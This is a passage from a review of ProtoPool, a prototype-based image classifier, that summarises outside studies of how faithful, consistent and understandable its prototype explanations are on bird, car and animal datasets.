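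For each bird photograph in the test set, the benchmark takes the prototype with the highest activation and draws a rectangle around the top 10 per cent of its similarity map. An algorithm then changes the pixels outside the rectangle in 40 small steps, choosing the changes that lower the activation most. The activation would stay the same if it depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle.

Sacha and colleagues tested four models with a ResNet-34 backbone and averaged the results over three training runs. In the table, the shift is the percentage of the total area covered by the old and new rectangles that lies in only one of them.

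| Model | Shift of the region (%) | Drop in activation (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |

Changes outside the highlighted rectangle alter ProtoPool's activations. The average drop is less than half of ProtoPNet's, and ProtoPool loses the least accuracy of the four models, but its highlighted rectangle moves the most. These are worst-case results, since ordinary photographs don't contain changes chosen to mislead the network, but they show that the activation depends partly on the image outside the rectangle.

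Sacha and colleagues also developed a remedy that hides parts of the images during training and penalises the network if a prototype's similarity map changes when only the highlighted region remains visible. This reduced the shift from 24.0 to 8.5 per cent in ProtoPNet, but in ProtoPool it only reduced the shift from 31.8 to 30.0 per cent and the drop in activation from 11.2 to 8.4.

The authors suggest that ProtoPool benefited least because focal similarity is already designed to produce salient explanations. But ProtoPool's region had shifted more than any other model's, so it had plenty to correct.

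The subtraction may be part of the reason. An attack can lower a focal activation without changing the best match, by making the rest of the image slightly more similar to the prototype. In the earlier example, raising the other 48 similarities from 0.4 to 1 reduces the activation from 5.49 to 4.90, or by 11 per cent. New areas of high similarity could also move or stretch the rectangle. Testing ProtoPool without focal similarity would show whether this is the cause, but Sacha and colleagues report no such test.

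### How much of a decision the prototypes settle

Even if every highlighted region were accurate, a few prototypes might not be enough to explain the decision. Soria and colleagues calculated how many are needed to guarantee a prediction. They list an image's prototypes from highest to lowest activation, assuming only that no unlisted prototype has a higher activation than the last one listed. The listed prototypes guarantee the prediction once no other class could score higher under that assumption.

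For a complete justification on the bird images, ProtoPool needed 67 prototypes on average, or 30.5 per cent of its pool. ProtoPNet needed 314, so the smaller pool does shorten the justification. But TesNet needed only 58 of its roughly 2,000.

Most users would accept less than a proof. Still, a ProtoPool class has at most ten prototypes, so even showing all of them usually falls well short of 67.

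### Colour, shape and convincing matches

A highlighted patch also doesn't show whether the network matched its colour, shape or texture. Nauta and colleagues had already noted this problem in their tree. Rymarczyk and colleagues list it among ProtoPool's limitations and note that it remains after projection.

The authors chose the names of the bird prototypes in the ProtoPool paper, such as "yellow feathers", from attributes that human annotators had assigned to the bird photographs. They removed the uncommon attributes, then looked at the five patches nearest to each prototype and picked the attributes that described them accurately. The names therefore describe what people see in the patches, which may differ from what the network responds to.

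*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProtoPool, is meant to remove the ambiguity by separating colour from shape and texture. One branch of its network receives only a greyscale image and the other only colours. Each branch scores how closely the image resembles each prototype, and the network multiplies the two scores. A bird's head might score 0.9 for shape and texture but only 0.1 for colour, so the user could see that the match failed because of colour.

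In the same paper, Pach and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on colour by shifting the hues of the bird photographs while keeping the brightness the same. The accuracy of PIP-Net, a 2023 prototype network that doesn't separate colour from shape, fell from 83.9 to 53.0 per cent, while LucidPPN's fell from 81.9 to 71.7 per cent. Pach and colleagues did not run this test on ProtoPool, which, like PIP-Net, combines colour and shape in one similarity.

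Pach and colleagues then ran two user studies. In the first, 90 people saw the prototypes for a model's two most likely classes and guessed which class it had chosen. Those shown LucidPPN's explanations did significantly better than those shown PIP-Net's. A version of LucidPPN that doesn't separate colour did about as well, so the separation was not the main reason. Pach and colleagues credit most of the gain to training that ties each prototype to a particular body part.

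In the second study, 40 people rated how much colour had influenced LucidPPN's decisions. When they saw the pictures without the resemblance scores, they did no better than chance, even though the display showed colour separately. With the scores, they did 23 per cent better.

Prototype explanations can also look convincing when they shouldn't. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, found that a bird classifier could reach about 85 per cent accuracy with prototypes taken from photographs of cars. They tested ProtoViT, a different network, but their warning applies to any explanation that relies on visual resemblance. People tend to see the similarity they expect, so a match that looks right is weak evidence of how the network decided.

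## Whether people can follow ProtoPool's decisions

An explanation based on prototypes can be hard to follow for four reasons. The reader may not recognise what a prototype depicts, or may not see why the network matched it to a region of the new photograph. The same prototype may match a wing in one photograph and the feet in another. Even a reader who accepts every match may not be able to tell which class the network chose. Researchers outside the ProtoPool team have studied all four problems.

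Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested all but the third with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained six prototype networks on the birds, the cars and a set of seven animal groups, such as foxes, wolves and domestic cats. All six had a ResNet-18 backbone, which is shallower than any in the ProtoPool paper. Two of the networks are new here: Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are made of several pieces that can shift position, and SPARROW, which adds training terms to keep prototypes narrow and distinct. The table gives percentages across all three datasets.

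| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

### Recognising a prototype

Workers saw two training photographs side by side, each with a prototype from a different method outlined. They had to imagine someone pointing at the outlined region and saying that this is a bird, or a car, because of this part. A good region contained identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. Workers could accept one region, both or neither.

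Workers accepted 61 per cent of ProtoPool's prototypes. The experiment covered 1,304 pairs and seven methods (the six networks and one that finds visual concepts without classifying), and each method received roughly 370 judgements. With that sample size, the four-point gap between ProtoPool and ProtoPNet could be due to chance, but the 28-point gap between ProtoPool and ProtoTree is too large for that. In a separate round, workers had to choose one region from each pair, and they chose ProtoTree's over ProtoPool's 64 per cent of the time.

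This result is the opposite of the one from the study in the ProtoPool paper, where workers rated ProtoPool's features as more salient than ProtoTree's. The two studies measured different things, and a salient feature, such as a bright spot on a twig, can still be a poor reason to classify an image as a bird.

The displays also differed. Rymarczyk and colleagues laid the whole activation map over the photograph, so workers could see whether the activation was concentrated or spread out, which is what focal similarity changes. Davoodi and colleagues outlined only the area with activation values above 70 per cent. A diffuse map from ProtoTree would look poor as an overlay but acceptable as an outline.

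Davoodi and colleagues used a ResNet-18 backbone for every network. Their ProtoTree was still about as accurate as the original, which used ResNet-50. But their ProtoPool reached only 49.5 per cent accuracy on the cars, below the 70 per cent they required on the birds and cars, and far below the 89.3 per cent that the ProtoPool paper reports with ResNet-34. Since the results pool all three datasets, the badly trained car model probably lowered ProtoPool's score.

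So both results may be right, since ProtoPool's prototypes may be more compact than ProtoTree's but less often on a useful part of the object. Asking workers both questions about the same prototypes would show whether this is so.

### Matching it to the new photograph

In the second experiment, workers saw a prototype beside the region it matched in a new photograph and judged whether the two showed the same thing. The researchers chose the prototypes that mattered most to the network's decision. Workers accepted 32 per cent of ProtoPool's matches, the lowest share of the six networks. Even TesNet, the best, reached only 43 per cent, so workers rejected most of the matches meant to explain each network's decisions.

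ProtoPool does better against ProtoTree in a direct comparison than one would expect from the totals. When workers had to choose between a match from each, they preferred ProtoPool's 60 per cent of the time.

Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups. It classified about 88 per cent of the images correctly, although its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. This can happen because a classifier only needs a photograph of a fox to be closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if a person would say it resembles none of them. Having fewer prototypes makes a network easier to read, but each one may then stand for a wider range of image regions. ProtoPool's small pool is its main advantage, but it may also have this drawback.

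### Keeping one meaning across images

The best independent result for ProtoPool comes from Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on human raters. This was possible with the bird photographs because annotators have marked the positions of 15 body parts, such as the breast, an eye or a leg.

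To measure a prototype's consistency, researchers take every test image of its class, draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point where the prototype is most active, and record which body parts lie inside. The prototype counts as consistent if the same body part falls inside the box in at least 80 per cent of the images. The consistency score is the percentage of a network's prototypes that pass.

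ProtoPool's consistency scores ranged from 32 to 49 per cent across five backbones, compared with 15 to 32 for ProtoPNet and 47 to 63 for TesNet. ProtoTree scored lowest, at 10 to 22 per cent, even though it did well with the Mechanical Turk workers. People can easily recognise a part in one photograph even if the same prototype matches a different part in the next. The ProtoTree models in this comparison were also much less accurate than the other networks. But with the iNaturalist backbone, where ProtoTree reached its usual 82.2 per cent accuracy, its consistency was still only 16 per cent, against 35 for ProtoPool.

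Huang and colleagues' explanation for ProtoPNet's low scores may also account for ProtoPool's lead over it. ProtoPNet penalises matches with other species, so a prototype for a Chipping Sparrow's wing must not match the nearly identical wing of a Field Sparrow. When Huang and colleagues changed their own version of ProtoPNet so that each prototype affected only its own class, consistency on ResNet-34 rose from 53 to 68 per cent. ProtoPool's weights start out with the same restriction, and ProtoPool can assign one wing prototype to both sparrows.

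The score is fairly lenient. The box covers about a tenth of the image, enough to include much of a bird's head in a cropped photograph, and a prototype passes whether it responds to the colour of the head or the shape of the beak. More important for ProtoPool, the score compares images only within one class, so it doesn't test whether a shared prototype means the same thing in every class that shares it. A prototype could pass in two warbler classes even if it marks the belly in every photograph of one and the back in every photograph of the other.

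Huang and colleagues also added random noise to the photographs and checked whether the box still contained the same body parts. It did in 55 to 63 per cent of cases for ProtoPool, close to ProtoPNet's 54 to 60. When Schlinge and colleagues made small changes to brightness, colour and compression, ProtoPool's point of highest similarity also moved, while the broader pattern stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for the usual display, which is built around the highest point.

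### Predicting the decision

To test whether people could follow a whole decision, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, each with its matching region and its confidence relative to the top prototype. They labelled each prototype with its class number instead of a name, so that workers couldn't use what they knew about birds or cars. The workers then guessed which class the network had picked. They were right 85 to 96 per cent of the time for four of the networks and 49 per cent for ProtoPool. The researchers left out ProtoTree because a list of ten prototypes doesn't represent a path through a tree.

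The display suits the other networks much better, so the result is weaker evidence against ProtoPool than it looks. Each of the other networks' prototypes belongs to one class, so a worker can often identify the network's choice by finding the class number that occurs most often. ProtoPool's prototypes each belong to several classes, and Davoodi and colleagues listed three for each, which gives workers up to 30 numbers to weigh. Three may also be too few. If most slots are in use, a prototype serves about ten classes, so the list can omit the class the network chose.

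The choice of photographs probably matters too. The researchers kept only photographs for which the ten most active prototypes led the network to the same decision as all the prototypes together. For ProtoPool, this held for 12 per cent of the bird images. On the animal set, ProtoPool had only 12 prototypes, so the top ten will nearly always give the same decision as all 12. Most of its examples in this test therefore probably came from the animals, where the prototypes serve seven classes and their labels overlap heavily.

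The 12 per cent figure has a similar problem. In ProtoPNet, the ten most active prototypes often include most of the predicted class's own ten, but in ProtoPool, the ten most active prototypes in the pool are a different set from those in the predicted class's ten slots. A photograph of a warbler can strongly activate prototypes that the warbler's class doesn't use, so keeping only the top ten can discard much of the evidence for the right class. The explanations in the ProtoPool paper instead show prototypes from the predicted class, with each one's weight and contribution.

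That display would certainly be easier to read, but, as with ProtoPNet, it wouldn't show why the other classes scored lower. The cut at ten is also only part of the problem. In a test that didn't depend on workers' understanding, Davoodi and colleagues kept 100 of the 202 bird prototypes, and the network made its original decision only 39 per cent of the time.

### How many prototypes take part

Schlinge and colleagues found the same dependence on many prototypes when they retrained ProtoPool on four datasets. They counted a prototype as active in an image if its activation was more than a tenth of the highest one. On average, about 168 of ProtoPool's 205 bird prototypes were active in a photograph, and about 170 of its 201 car prototypes. ProtoPNet had far more active bird prototypes, 1,348, but they were a smaller share of its 2,000. Focal similarity limits where in a photograph a prototype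 responds, but most of the pool still responds somewhere.

The bird network also departed far from positive reasoning. Its last layer had 0.54 negative weights for every positive one, compared with 0.25 in ProtoPNet. About 4 per cent of the layer's weights were non-zero, or about 79 per class if each class had ten slots, as in the original. Each species' score therefore depended on dozens of other species' slots. The car network stayed much closer to the design, with about 14 non-zero weights per class and 0.11 negative weights for every positive one.

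Schlinge and colleagues link ProtoPool's high background overlap on the bird images to prototype sharing, because leaves, branches and water appear with many species and so are natural candidates for a shared prototype.

Two other datasets were more informative. NICO contains ten kinds of animals, which the researchers split by colour so that the backgrounds in training and testing differed. AWA2 has 50 kinds, and the network had to predict visible attributes such as stripes. One image can have several of these attributes.

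| Data | Network | Accuracy (%) | Active prototypes per image | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ProtoPool | 67.3 | 168 of 205 | 0.54 |
| | ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 1,348 of 2,000 | 0.25 |
| NICO | ProtoPool | 89.9 | 3 of 50 | 0.04 |
| | ProtoPNet | 90.0 | 16 of 50 | 0.46 |
| AWA2 | ProtoPool | 46.3 | 88 of 168 | 0.24 |
| | ProtoPNet | 43.9 | 184 of 490 | 0.95 |

On NICO, a reader could take in the three or so active prototypes at a glance. Sharing seems to work best when the classes differ obviously or when the labels are shared features, such as stripes. The ProtoPool paper covered neither case.

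Schlinge and colleagues warn that their training was not optimal, and say they wanted to see which properties remain under such conditions. They trained on about half of each dataset and used shorter prototype vectors of 128 numbers. They put the resulting loss of accuracy at 5 to 10 per cent, but it was larger on the birds, where their 67.3 per cent is 13 points below even ProtoPool's original result with the shallower ResNet-34. The negative weights may therefore result from poor training of the bird network. Poor training is less likely to explain the number of active prototypes, which was just as high on the cars, where accuracy was much closer to the original.

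Soria and colleagues used proofs to find that an average of 67 prototypes guarantees a ProtoPool decision on the birds. This is hard to reconcile with the 39 per cent above. A guarantee holds even if the unlisted prototypes contribute nothing, so 100 prototypes must preserve the decision for every image that needs 100 or fewer for a guarantee. With an average of 67, that would normally be most images. The two networks probably differed. Soria and colleagues' version reached 82.5 per cent accuracy, whereas Davoodi and colleagues required only 70 per cent.

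The same researchers also work out guarantees from individual pairs of a patch and a prototype. If a patch is close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from a second, the patch can't be close to the second, so each known distance limits the unknown ones. For focal similarity, which subtracts a prototype's average similarity from its highest, they have to limit both quantities. Suppose the known pairs place the highest similarity between 5 and 6 and the average between 0.4 and 0.8. The activation then lies between 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 and 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, a wider range than for the maximum alone, because the uncertainties add up.

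With the tighter of two methods, ProtoPool needed 272 such pairs on average and ProtoPNet needed 1,349. The computation took about eight seconds per image for ProtoPool and about 40 minutes for ProtoPNet. Some of this advantage may come from the set-up. The published percentages imply that ProtoPool's image grid had only about nine cells in this test, compared with 49 in the original, and a coarser grid means fewer pairs to list. Soria and colleagues also advise caution in comparing raw sizes between networks. Even 272 comparisons are too many for a person to read through, so these guarantees are more useful for auditing the network than for looking up a bird.

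Soria and colleagues failed to train ProtoPool on their other two datasets, of flowers and pets. Together with the 49.5 per cent on cars, this suggests that ProtoPool is hard to train outside its authors' own settings. If so, a weak result from another group may reflect either the design or an unlucky choice of settings.

### Open problems in the field

Zieliński also co-wrote *This looks like what?*, a review of 53 papers from 2019 to 2025. It says that part-prototype networks "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice" because training never specifies what a prototype should mean to a person. It also describes the gap between how people and networks judge similarity as unresolved, and adds that training the same network twice can produce different prototypes and so different explanations.

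ProtoPool is one of their examples. Its single patches for a Brown Thrasher are ambiguous, and a later variant shows several patches for each prototype so the reader can look for what they have in common. This helps, but the reader still has to guess the concept. The review also describes a dilemma about pool size that ProtoPool didn't resolve. People find a small set of prototypes easier to interpret, but a larger set lets the network learn more meaningful ones. Sharing prototypes removes duplicates, but it doesn't show how many a task needs.

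The paper also admits that the field has no agreed way to judge explanations, and that researchers rarely test them with domain experts on real tasks because of the cost. Publications in its sample peaked in 2023 and then declined. One possible reason it gives is that the problems are hard and the way forward is unclear.

They want networks whose prototypes vary in size and shape and that account for how prototypes relate to one another. They also want definitions of a "visual concept" that draw on research into human perception. To make similarity clearer, they suggest separating colour, shape and texture, or changing one of them in the image and checking whether the prototype still responds. They are wary of having a language model write captions for the prototypes, since a caption reflects that model's analysis of the patch and may have little to do with why the network matched it. For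 evaluation, they propose common metrics and artificial test images, which would make failures easier to diagnose.

They would also let experts add, remove and reweight prototypes, though they note that accuracy can fall when people reject features the network relies on. One such edit could affect more classes in ProtoPool than in ProtoPNet. Deleting a twig prototype, for example, would remove it from every species that uses it, which saves work if none of them need it but does more damage if some do.
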